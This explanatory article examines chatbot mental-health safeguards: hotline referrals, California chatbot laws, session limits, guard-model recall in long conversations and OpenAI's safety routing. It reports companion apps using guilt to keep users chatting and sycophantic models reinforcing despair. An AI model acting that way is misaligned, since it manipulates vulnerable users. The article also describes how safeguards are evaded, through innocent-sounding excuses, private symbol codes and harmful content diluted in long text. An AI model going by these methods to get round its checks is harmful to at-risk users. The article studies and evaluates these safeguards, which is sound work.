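Two differences should weaken the cycle for chatbots. The first is that language models interpret disguised words much better than hashtag filters do. A hashtag filter compares letters, so changing a single letter can defeat it. A language model has learned from a lot of misspelled and slangy text, and it interprets each word in the context of the conversation. Classifiers built on such models still do worse with indirect language, as results on ROOST's handwritten test set showed, but a new spelling alone probably does little to evade them.

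A private chat also has no audience. Instagram users needed codes that hid posts from moderators but still let strangers who understood the codes find them. Because strangers could find and understand these posts, the codes spread and researchers could decode them. Chatbot users have no peers in the conversation to learn from, although they can exchange tips elsewhere. If they want a reply about how they feel, they also can't disguise a message so thoroughly that the model fails to interpret it.

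Users who want forbidden information can also ask for it in plain words and misstate their purpose. *Beyond Simulations*, the study of the mental health chatbot Ash, tested this by sending models requests about eating disorders that could draw harmful answers, then following up with a short, innocent-sounding reason for asking. An automated judge scored the replies. The harmful share rose from 18% to 34% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and from 38% to 91% for Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, it was already 54% before the excuse and 52% after it.

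In a separate test, the researchers spread the excuses over several messages and asked for information about methods of suicide and self-harm. The models responded safely nearly every time. The difference may come from training, since developers have worked for years on withholding self-harm instructions and probably less on diet advice that is dangerous only to some people. The researchers ran all the tested models without their products' external guardrails, and newer models have since replaced the OpenAI and Moonshot ones. Even so, the eating-disorder results resemble what happened on Instagram, because the models reacted to how a request was presented even though it sought the same information.

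A user can also set up a private code with the chatbot. The same study describes one such case, which its researchers found while reviewing real conversations with Ash. Ash's model is trained to recognize and respond to suicide risk. The classifier behind its crisis banner is separate and has no access to the model's replies or internal state.

The user described to Ash a code in which shapes and symbols stood for suicidal thoughts, self-harm scars and the like, and colors showed the level of risk. Later, the user referred only to the shapes, symbols and colors. The classifier did not trigger because those messages did not explicitly mention self-harm or suicide, but the model recognized the code and gave the user crisis resources.

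This is one anecdote, and four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. But it fits the rest of their audit, in which the model usually provided crisis resources in conversations the classifier had missed. They do not say whether the user was trying to avoid detection. Someone who explains a code to a chatbot is not hiding its meaning from the chatbot, and may just find a symbol easier to write than the words.

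Unlike the Instagram tags, this code may never have had more than one user, so no list of banned terms could have included it. But the user had explained it, so any safeguard that could see the explanation had a chance of understanding the later messages. That is probably why the model succeeded. A classifier that reads the whole conversation, as Sword Health's MindGuard does, might have succeeded too.

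Neither is likely to help if the user explains the code in one chat and uses it in another, unless a memory feature carries the explanation over. The model could also start using the code itself. An output classifier that checks each reply separately, as Mila's does, would then have only shapes and colors to score, even if the reply encouraged the user to act.

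## Hotline referrals and crisis banners

Like Ash, most large chatbots can now refer a user to a crisis line. The benefit depends on whether crisis lines help callers, how many users follow the referral, and whether the referral harms those who don't.

### Forms of referral

A referral that the model writes itself can fit the conversation, but the model can get the details wrong. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pichowicz and colleagues tested 29 chatbots and found that most offered emergency resources but often could not give accurate information about them.

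Claude's crisis banner displays helplines supplied by ThroughLine, a company that maintains an international directory of crisis services. ThroughLine can correct a phone number without anyone retraining the model. But someone who says they called a crisis line last week and it went badly may see the same banner again.

Some companies, including Google, now let users contact a crisis line directly from the chat, so they have less to do to get help. Zuromski and colleagues, who work at the American service Crisis Text Line, want researchers to study a "warm handoff", in which the chatbot connects the user to a human counselor in real time. Nobody has tested whether this improves outcomes for chatbot users, and developers would have to decide what happens when no counselor is free.

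ChatGPT's trusted contact feature relies on a friend or relative instead of a counselor. The user names someone in advance, and OpenAI can alert that person if it detects a serious risk of self-harm. The feature resembles the alerts OpenAI sends to parents of teenagers, except that the user chooses who receives them. The user doesn't have to ask for help during a crisis, but the feature only works for people who have set it up.

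### Whether crisis lines help callers

*The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reviewed 33 studies published between 1990 and May 2018 and rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. About 80% of the studies had a high risk of bias, and only one had a low risk.

Many of the studies compared callers' condition at the start and end of a call. King and colleagues, for example, had independent raters listen to 100 recorded calls to a children's helpline in Australia. Suicidal thoughts decreased during the calls and the callers' mental state improved, though 14% of callers were still suicidal at the end. People tend to call when they feel worst, so some would probably have felt better soon anyway. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement the calls caused. Many of the reviewed studies also left out the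 callers at highest risk.

Hoffberg and colleagues found only two randomized trials. In the stronger one, Gould and colleagues monitored 1,507 calls to the American national lifeline, now called 988, while its centers were introducing a training program in suicide intervention. The odds that a caller seemed less suicidal by the end of the call were 1.74 times as high if the counselor had taken the training. This is good evidence that the counselor's approach matters, but it is little evidence of how callers would have fared without calling, because everyone in the trial reached a counselor.

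The quality of hotlines has also varied widely. Mishara and colleagues listened to 1,431 calls to an American network in 2003 and 2004. In half of the calls, helpers did not ask about suicidal thoughts, and in 15.6% they fell below minimum standards. In four calls, the helper told the caller to go ahead with suicide. A decade later, Ramchand and colleagues monitored 241 calls to ten hotlines in California. Counselors at centers in the national network asked about current suicidal thoughts in 77% of calls, compared with 52% at other centers. The hotline a chatbot recommends may therefore affect the quality of help a user gets.

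The evidence is thinnest for written conversations, the form of crisis support most similar to using a chatbot. The review included three studies of online chat services and none of text messaging. Zuromski and colleagues write that text-based services seem to reduce distress in the short term, but they consider the evidence on suicidal thoughts and behavior insufficient. Crisis lines probably calm many of the people who contact them, but it is much less certain whether they prevent suicides.

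### Whether people follow a referral

About 3,800 people a month take an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on the website of 113, the Dutch suicide prevention helpline. About 70% of them score in the severe range, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) tested whether a short message could persuade more of them to do so.

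The researchers recruited visitors aged 16 or over who had severe suicidal thoughts and had not said they were very likely to call. They asked all 1,222 participants why they might not want to talk to a counselor, then randomly assigned half to see the helpline's usual advice and half to see a message that addressed their reason. Someone afraid to talk about their feelings, for example, read a message about that fear, with quotes from a person who had sought help and from two counselors. The most common reason was "I don’t think that my problems are serious enough." The average participant scored about 33 out of 50 on the test of suicidal thoughts, where 21 counts as severe.

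At the end, participants chose between two buttons, one to leave the page and one to contact the helpline. The table shows how many of the 772 people who finished the trial chose the helpline.

| Participants who finished | Tailored message | Usual advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All (772) | 33.1% | 35.7% |
| Men (244) | 33% | 35% |
| Middle-aged people (172) | 32% | 27% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The odds ratio for the whole sample was 0.87, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.64 to 1.18, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a small one. The message did not clearly work better for men or middle-aged people, who especially interested the researchers because both groups have a high risk of suicide. Older participants were less likely to use the link, whichever text they read.

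The tailored message did make people say they were more likely to contact the helpline. Their average rating on a five-point scale rose from 2.41 to 2.78, compared with a rise from 2.40 to 2.55 in the other group. But these are only intentions, and because the helpline is anonymous, the researchers could not check whether anyone called later. About 37% of participants also dropped out, and when the researchers filled in the missing answers statistically, the effect on men's intentions disappeared.

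The high use of the link in both groups may be the more interesting result. Even counting every dropout as a non-user, about 22% used it, more than twice the usual figure, among people who had not been keen to call. People who volunteer for a study may be unusually willing to follow its suggestions, and clicking a link doesn't mean they talked to a counselor. But having to choose between two buttons may have mattered more than any of the text. If so, a banner that users can ignore while they keep typing is a weak way to present a helpline.

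Chatbot developers could test this fairly easily because they can see how often users click on a banner. Zuromski and colleagues note that these data stay inside the companies and that no research has measured whether young people use the resources chatbots recommend. They describe two earlier trials as promising. Both tested messages that address people's reasons for not seeking help, and one took place on social media. The Dutch result suggests that developers shouldn't assume such messages will work in a chatbot.

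### What happens to people who don't call

Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, asked 53 American adults to describe a time they had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. They also interviewed 16 experts, some clinicians and the rest advocates for particular communities. Five of the study's ten authors worked at Microsoft, which makes the chatbot Copilot.

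None of the 53 reported contacting a helpline afterward, including those whose chatbot had repeatedly suggested one. One person complained that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep without calling. More than half of the respondents had never tried a helpline in any crisis.

Many did seek other help. After the conversation, 22% used a coping technique that the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. Another 16% went to sleep, which Ajmani and colleagues count as a sign that the immediate danger had eased.

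The respondents' reasons for choosing a chatbot help explain why a phone number had so little appeal. A third feared that other people would judge them, and about a quarter did not want to burden anyone. A crisis line offers a conversation with a person, which many of them were trying to avoid. The researchers still want chatbots to give referrals, but they propose that the chatbot first help the person decide whom to contact and what to say. They accept that this may be unsuitable when someone needs help immediately.

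These answers also point to a problem with trusted contacts. Distressing events involving other people triggered 40% of the crises, and one respondent turned to AI because their boyfriend, who was their only support, was also the source of the trouble. An alert to him might have made things worse. Users would need an easy way to change the contact, and might not think to do it during an argument.

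Ajmani and colleagues recruited a self-selected sample through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, an advocacy group, and paid participants $50 for a survey that took about 45 minutes. Such a sample can show that some people find referrals frustrating and can suggest why, but it cannot show how common the reaction is. Nearly 80% of respondents were satisfied with their chatbot conversation, but people who had stopped using chatbots after a bad experience may have been less likely to take part, and the survey could not include anyone who had died. The researchers also relied on participants' memories instead of collecting transcripts.

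The absence of helpline calls is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Only four respondents said that they had turned to the chatbot while actively suicidal, and the study does not report how many of the 53 received a referral. Even if all of them did, and 5% of people follow such referrals, a random sample of 53 would contain no callers about one time in 15. A 5% rate could matter a lot at ChatGPT's scale. OpenAI's estimates imply that about 1.2 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 5% of them would be 60,000.

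The claim that referrals harm people who ignore them rests on a few complaints. Frustration matters, especially if it makes someone stop talking, but nobody has compared similar users who did and did not receive a referral. Repeating the referral less often would be easier to justify than removing it. A person who has declined to call three times has little to gain from reading the number a fourth time, unless the danger has increased.

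### Referrals in a harmful conversation

A lawsuit filed in 2026 blames Google's chatbot Gemini for a man's suicide. Google says Gemini referred him to a crisis hotline many times. The Improve the News Foundation publishes short summaries of opposing views on the news. One summary defends Google, adding that Gemini told the man it was an AI and presenting the referrals as evidence that such protocols work.

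They are evidence that Gemini gave referrals, but the rest of the conversation could still have been harmful, as in the Raine case. Repeated referrals may count against a company, since they suggest that the system kept detecting the danger while the conversation continued.

The court will have to decide whether Gemini contributed to the man's death. It would help to know what Gemini wrote around each referral and whether the man ever contacted the hotline, but the court can't learn either from the number of referrals.

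### What California requires

California nevertheless made that number part of its reporting system through *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243), which became law in October 2025. The law covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes like customer service, along with some video game characters and voice assistants. Because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on how a company advertises it, the law probably covers general chatbots such as ChatGPT as well as apps sold as companions.

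An operator may not let its chatbot engage with users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include a notification that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The operator must publish details of the protocol on its website. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell them that the chatbot is AI and remind them to take breaks.

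From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their protocols and giving the number of referral notifications they issued in the previous calendar year. They need not report how many users contacted a crisis service or what else the chatbot told them. A company that lowered its classifier's threshold could report many more referrals without helping any more people. According to a later analysis by the California Legislature, legislators had also replaced a requirement for outside audits with self-reporting and exempted smart speakers and video games, and the bill lost some support because of these changes.

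People injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus attorney's fees.

### The dispute over reflexive referrals

Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, and Ray Yeh, a law student there, think that rules like these will backfire. They argue in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* that companies cannot reliably prevent suicide but may be sued over any conversation later linked to one. The company's safest response is then to push 988 at the first sign of distress or end the conversation, even if this doesn't help the user.

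According to Miers and Yeh, many people open up to chatbots because the stakes feel low, and a reflexive referral can cause shame or frustration and make them stop confiding. They point out that Question, Persuade, Refer, a method for talking to suicidal people, puts trust and open dialogue before the referral. They want lawmakers to consider a liability shield similar to Section 230, the American law that protects websites from many lawsuits over what their users post. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* supports such a shield, arguing that it would let companies build systems in which AI identifies risk and trained humans step in.

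SB 243 is narrower than this criticism implies. It requires a referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, not whenever someone is sad, and it does not tell companies to end the conversation. It lets people sue over violations of the law, not over every conversation that precedes a death, though it leaves other kinds of lawsuit available. But a missed referral can cost a company at least $1,000, and the statute sets no penalty for an unnecessary one, which gives companies a reason to set their thresholds for referral low. Miers and Yeh fear this outcome, but they have no data showing that companies have responded this way, and their main precedent is the moderation of suicide-related posts on social media.

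Supporters of stricter rules doubt that the conversation is worth protecting. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which sycophantic chatbots win users' trust and reinforce their harmful beliefs. If so, interrupting the conversation could help the user, and a liability shield would protect the company responsible.

The committee was considering AB 1988, a bill by Assemblymember Gail Pellerin that would require more than a referral. When a user first credibly expressed an intent or desire to harm themselves or others, the chatbot would have to show 988 and warn that a second such statement within 72 hours would pause the conversation. After the second statement, the chatbot would stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the case. Pellerin argues that "every minute matters" and that chatbots should not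 replace human help, according to the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Companion Chatbots* (2026). Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, a care provider, sponsors the bill.

The bill addresses part of the complaint about blunt responses. The company would have to acknowledge the person's distress without judgment in the warning, could not describe the pause as a punishment, and could not rely on keywords alone for detection. But the warning would also state that mentioning suicide again will end the conversation. Someone who wants to keep talking would then have a reason to hide how they feel, which is the outcome Miers and Yeh predict. Classifier errors would also pause conversations with people in no danger. The bill reached the state Senate in May 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1988* (2026).

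California went further for minors in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The law requires built-in mental health resources and time limits, and companies must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). OpenAI supported it. Companies must either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026).

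An alert to a parent can bring help to a teenager who would ignore a hotline number. But Zuromski and colleagues list fear that parents will be notified among the barriers that keep suicidal young people from seeking help, and they warn that involving a parent can be dangerous for some. Nobody has yet measured how many teenagers will tell a chatbot less once they know it may alert their parents.

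## Session limits and break reminders

Adam's Law requires time limits for minors. ChatGPT and Character.AI, an app where people chat with characters created by other users, have also shown break reminders to adults. These measures are partly meant to discourage dependence. Conversation length also matters because chatbots and the classifiers around them become less reliable as a conversation grows.

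### Why chatbots weaken in long conversations

In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model’s safety training may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later it may give an answer that its training was supposed to prevent.

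A model's weights don't change during a chat, so the effects of training remain, but the text the model reads before each reply grows. At the start, this text is a system prompt and one message, and training largely determines the response. Two hundred messages later, it includes about a hundred of the model's own replies. A language model continues a text in a way that fits what came before. If its replies have been warm and agreeable about increasingly dark subjects, another such reply fits better than sudden caution, so each small concession makes the next more likely.

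OpenAI did not explain the cause, so this account is partly inference. But it fits a known attack on chatbots, in which the attacker places many examples of harmful answers before the real request. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) used this attack as a test. A distressed user could unintentionally create similar conditions over weeks of conversation.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations selected because they were likely to go wrong. The chart it published covered requests for self-harm instructions, so it is weak evidence of whether the models still gradually start agreeing with a user's despair or delusions.

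### How length affects classifiers

Reading the whole conversation gives a classifier context, but the *LongGuard* experiments show that it also has a drawback. Chen and colleagues tested 13 guard models, which are classifiers built on language models, on 30,400 texts. To make each text, they took a short passage labeled safe or unsafe from one of 17 existing safety benchmarks and hid it in harmless text from Wikipedia. The texts ranged from 256 to 32,768 words, and the passage appeared at the beginning, at the end or at one of three points in between. The team tested two of the models at both a strict and a loose setting, which gave 15 sets of results.

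The table shows recall on the unsafe texts for six of the models and for all 15 sets of results. At 100 words per message, the longest texts are as long as a conversation of about 330 messages.

| Guard model | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 84% | 81% | 69% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 92% | 87% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66% | 26% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 56% | 9% | 7% |
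| ShieldGemma 9B | 41% | 7% | 0% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86% | 14% | 0.1% |
| Average of all 15 | 73% | 44% | 23% |

The guards labeled safe texts about as accurately at the longest length as at the shortest, so length mainly made them miss danger.

To find out why, Chen and colleagues filled the long texts with copies of the unsafe passage instead of Wikipedia articles. Recall then fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the loss came from dilution by harmless text rather than from length itself. A language model gives each part of a text a weight, called attention, and these weights add up to a fixed total. In six guards the team examined closely, the unsafe passage's share of attention fell by a factor of three to five as the harmless text grew. When the researchers hid the harmless text from these guards, recall on the longer texts rose from 48% to 70%.

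Some guards did much worse when the passage was in the middle of the text. WildGuard and ShieldGemma detected almost nothing in long texts, wherever the passage was. WildGuard and one of NVIDIA's guards also gave answers in the wrong format for more than a third of the longest texts, which made those answers unusable by software. The first two models in the table did much better, so developers can avoid a lot of the loss by choosing a different guard.

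None of these texts was a crisis conversation. With excerpts from real chatbot conversations in place of Wikipedia, average recall for the six guards still fell from 69% to 27%. A conversation in which someone repeatedly mentions suicide resembles the test with repeated passages, where recall fell less. But a person whose delusion develops over hundreds of mild messages may never write a passage that a guard would flag, however short the input.

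One remedy is to split the conversation into pieces, check each one, and raise an alarm if the guard flags any of them. Chen and colleagues tried this with pieces of 64 to 512 words, depending on the length of the text. A combined score for recall and precision rose from 65 to 82 out of 100, but the false alarm rate also rose, from 17% to 29%. With 256-word pieces, the guards flagged 45% of the safe texts at the longest length, because any one of 128 pieces could trigger an alarm. Splitting also removes the context that reading the whole conversation would provide. A user could explain a private code in one piece and use it in another, as the Ash user did across messages.

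### From a reminder to a ban

The mildest intervention is a reminder that the user can dismiss. ChatGPT began showing one on August 4, 2025, according to OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). During a long session, a pop-up asks whether this is "a good time for a break" and offers two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI did not say how long a session has to last before the pop-up appears, and it planned to keep adjusting the timing. Character.AI at one point reminded every user after an hour of chatting, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*. SB 243 now requires break reminders for users known to be minors.

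A company can show break reminders to everyone because they need no classifier and do little harm when unnecessary. But users can dismiss them with one click, and taking a break does not undo the weakening described above. If a user returns to the same conversation an hour later, the model and the classifier still process the same long text, and only starting a new conversation avoids this.

The chatbot may also undermine the reminder. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites an audit of six major companion apps, five of which answered users' goodbyes with emotional manipulation, such as appeals to guilt. These replies significantly increased engagement. A generic pop-up probably has less influence than pleas to stay from a character the user is fond of. Retraining could remove these pleas, which a reminder leaves in place.

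Some policies require a different kind of reminder, which tells users that they are talking to an AI. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and a colleague argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that these reminders are unlikely to significantly reduce risks for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot. The reminders could also deepen the distress of isolated users, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. The two researchers did not run a trial, and they accept that carefully timed reminders may help in some contexts. Reminders seem more likely to help someone who believes the chatbot is conscious, though a one-line notice may not do much against a belief that the chatbot has encouraged.

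A forced pause temporarily stops the user from continuing the chat. California's AB 1988 would require a pause based on what the user writes rather than how long they have been chatting.

Character.AI went further after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children. On October 29, 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25, Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower the limit over the following weeks, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. Minors made up about 10% of its 20 million users, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. They could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with the characters.

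The company said it was responding partly to questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". For a company that relied on content filters, this is an important concession that the relationship with the chatbot may itself cause harm, which no filter on individual messages would remove.

An age ban can only be as effective as its age check. Character.AI planned to combine its own age-estimation model with outside tools. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about both the checks and broader harms from chatbots. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of the app, says that enforcement is weak and that it is easy to sign up with a false age. Its evidence that minors still gain access is anecdotal and comes mostly from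 TikTok, where young people share their characters and conversations.

OpenAI still lets teenagers use open-ended chat. In August 2026, it began rolling out a version of ChatGPT for them with what it called additional safety protections, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026).

Character.AI's rules will soon depend on a new owner. The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). On December 2 it announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million. The sale excludes the accounts and data of users under 18, and the buyer has promised to maintain the app's safety standards, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A court will consider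 the sale on December 7 and 8. The announcement does not specify whether the new owner will keep the ban for minors who sign up later.

### Evidence on users

No published trial appears to have measured whether break reminders, time caps or bans protect chatbot users. OpenAI's announcements give no figures for how many people stop chatting when the pop-up appears, although the company could easily measure this by showing the pop-up to a random half of eligible users.

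The closest evidence is a trial of giving up AI assistants altogether. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, a small effect, and these participants met more people in person. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 people answered that survey. The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state or broader psychological well-being during the two weeks.

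This is indirect evidence for session limits. Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84% of participants, and everyone had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent users. If two weeks without any AI has a small effect on such people, an occasional pop-up would presumably have an even smaller one. The effect could be larger for someone who spends every evening with a companion chatbot, but we can't tell from this trial. People in the trial who used AI for more hours a day benefited no more than others, but those who had used ChatGPT for longer overall benefited more.

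Session length may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults' views of their own dependence on AI, suggests that how often people use a chatbot and how their use changes over time are more useful warning signs than session length. Dependent participants reported using chatbots several times a day. A person who opens ChatGPT twenty times a day for five minutes might never see a reminder designed for long sessions. A daily cap would count the total time, but it would treat two hours spread over a day the same as two hours at 3 a.m.

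Attachment to a chatbot depends on how it behaves as well as how long people use it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes an experiment that adjusted a model's internal activity to vary how strongly it sought relationships with users, and asked participants each week how sad they felt when conversations ended. The relationship-seeking versions increased this sadness and every other measure of attachment, even as conversations with them became less appealing over time. A developer worried about dependence could therefore make the chatbot seek relationships less, as well as limit the time people spend with it. Not every companion chatbot seems to create a strong habit. In a 21-day trial of 183 people cited in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion.

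### When a limit does harm

A timer runs the same way regardless of what the user is going through. Someone may reach a daily cap just after disclosing a suicidal thought for the first time, and a locked screen could feel like the rejection they feared. Someone who chose a chatbot to avoid being judged, as many of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents did, might not call a friend instead.

A company could suspend the limit whenever it detects a crisis. Anthropic made a similar exception in August 2025, when it let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations but instructed them not to do so if a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. But such an exception works only if the danger is recognized, and a user who has reached a time limit is likely to be in a long conversation, where models and classifiers recognize danger least reliably.

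Permanently losing access can also hurt users. People can grieve when a bond with a protective figure breaks, and *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) applies this idea to users attached to an AI companion. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, some users accepted age restrictions and wanted sensible limits for younger people. Others described a sudden ban as the loss of something that helped them cope, and asked for time to adjust and for alternatives. One person stopped using a platform because it asked for face verification. These accounts can't show how common such reactions are, but they are a reason to reduce access gradually, as Character.AI did over about four weeks.

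In a new chat, the model's earlier replies no longer influence it, but the user's earlier warning signs are also lost unless the product carries notes from one chat to the next. If someone describes a plan at noon, reaches a limit and opens a new chat in the evening with a neutral question about a medicine, the model may receive only the question. In August 2025 OpenAI was still researching how to make ChatGPT respond appropriately in that situation. The user could also switch to a competitor's chatbot, which would have no record of the earlier conversation. A company's time limit covers only its own product, whereas Zhao and colleagues had to block dozens of assistants to keep people from using AI.

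Some crisis failures happen too early for a time limit to prevent them. In tests by Ash's researchers, a single short excuse raised the share of harmful replies about eating disorders from some models. Guard models also make mistakes on short texts, missing some unsafe passages at 256 words, so a person can receive a dangerous answer within the first few minutes.

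## Routing to reasoning models and telling the model about risk

A product that detects danger early in a chat can try to improve the next reply instead of blocking it. It can send the message to a different model, or it can give the same model more information or better instructions.

### How routing works

In late September 2025, ChatGPT's router could send a message that suggested distress to a different model from the one the user had chosen, and the reply appeared in the same chat. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that routing happens message by message and that any switch is temporary (quoted in Willison, 2025). Suppose a user spent an hour telling GPT-4o, an older model known for its agreeableness, about a breakup, then wrote that they saw no reason to keep going. Another model could answer that message, but if the user next asked what to cook for dinner, GPT-4o would answer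 again.

Switching one message at a time leaves most of the conversation with the model the user chose, but the second model has to continue a conversation that the first one shaped, including any replies that encouraged the user's despair. The router also has to recognize the danger again in every message. If it catches 90% of the messages that need switching, and its errors are independent, it has a 35% chance of catching ten in a row. Real errors probably cluster by user, so the router might catch nearly all of one user's messages and miss most of another's.

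### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI planned to route distressed users to reasoning models such as GPT-5 Thinking because it had trained them to reason over written safety rules before answering, a method called deliberative alignment. Trainers first give a model requests along with the relevant rules, and the model writes out how the rules apply before it replies. A second model, also given the rules, grades the results, and the trainers keep the best ones. They then train the model on these examples with the rules removed from the requests, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. Finally, the model practices on new requests, and a grader rewards replies that follow the rules.

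OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) reported that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently in the company's tests and better resisted attempts to get around them. Reasoning could help in a crisis because, before replying, the model can connect a question about medicine with something the user wrote an hour earlier. A model that answers immediately is more likely to continue in the tone of the conversation so far.

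The Decoder's *OpenAI will add new safety features to ChatGPT after criticism* cited outside evidence from Spiral-Bench, a test in which reasoning models were far less likely to reinforce dangerous beliefs and more often pushed back or recommended professional help. It also said nobody yet knew whether routing conversations to these models would make a difference.

### The rollout and the complaints

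OpenAI's September 2 plan mentioned routing conversations with signs of "acute distress". By the end of the month, Turley was describing a test that covered "sensitive and emotional topics", a much larger category. The Decoder noted the expansion and reported that users had identified a model variant called "gpt-5-chat-safety" answering some of their messages.

Many people who had chosen GPT-4o were angry. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that they could not turn the router off and that it was hard to tell when a switch had happened. One user complained of "silent overrides, secret safety routers". In the forum thread *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a paying customer objected that the switches were disrupting ongoing work.

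Another thread, *GPT 5 and 5 instant guardrails, censorships and re-routings*, contains a more worrying complaint. The poster credits ChatGPT with saving their life twice, and says they can no longer confide in it "without having a switch giving me phone numbers that I have tried before". They had found the people on those lines cold. This is one person's account, and it doesn't show that GPT-4o's replies were safe. But it describes a problem that a test of isolated replies would miss. Even if the second model's answer is sensible, the user may feel they have lost a confidant while opening up.

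The news article *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* reports that other users and many experts welcomed the change. It also reports that GPT-4o's agreeableness had fueled delusions and won the model devoted users.

Turley replied that the aim was for answers to follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, though this helped only people who already suspected a switch. OpenAI later described a note that sometimes appears under a routed reply and names the model, according to a post in *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025). The note partly addresses the complaint about secrecy, but an opt-out would be harder to justify on safety grounds because the people most attached to GPT-4o would be the most likely to use it.

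### How routing changed

ChatGPT sent messages that showed distress to reasoning models for only a few weeks. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI released a retrained version of GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's fast default model. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it performed "just as well" as GPT-5 Thinking on these messages. If a user had selected automatic mode or a non-reasoning model, the router would therefore send them to GPT-5 Instant, which could reply faster.

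After that, routing mainly affected people who had picked an older model. People using the default model got its answers even in a crisis. In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model at the center of the dispute, from ChatGPT.

ChatGPT also routes difficult questions to reasoning models, separately from the safety router. In December 2025 OpenAI stopped doing this automatically for users on its free and cheapest paid plans, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. This probably made little difference in crises, because OpenAI had already moved distressed messages to GPT-5 Instant. Automatic switching was back by mid-2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* describes a default model that can hand complex tasks to a reasoning model, and a setting that turns this off, but does not mention sensitive topics. The release notes up to August 2026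 list no further change to the safety router, so the October 2025 rule appears to have stayed in place, with newer default models replacing GPT-5 Instant.

### Does routing concede that the default model is worse?

A company that routes distressed users to a different model presumably believes that model will answer them better. One can argue that the company is therefore admitting a defect in its default model, and that it should fix the defect rather than work around it. Users whose distress the router misses still get the default model.

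OpenAI's tests support this argument for the model it was using when it announced the plan. The table shows the share of replies that did not violate OpenAI's policies, as reported in the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). The tests are deliberately difficult, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

| Test category | GPT-5 Thinking | Default model, August 2025 | Default model, October 2025 |
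| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-harm: intent | 95.9% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 97.9% | 85.8% | 94.3% |
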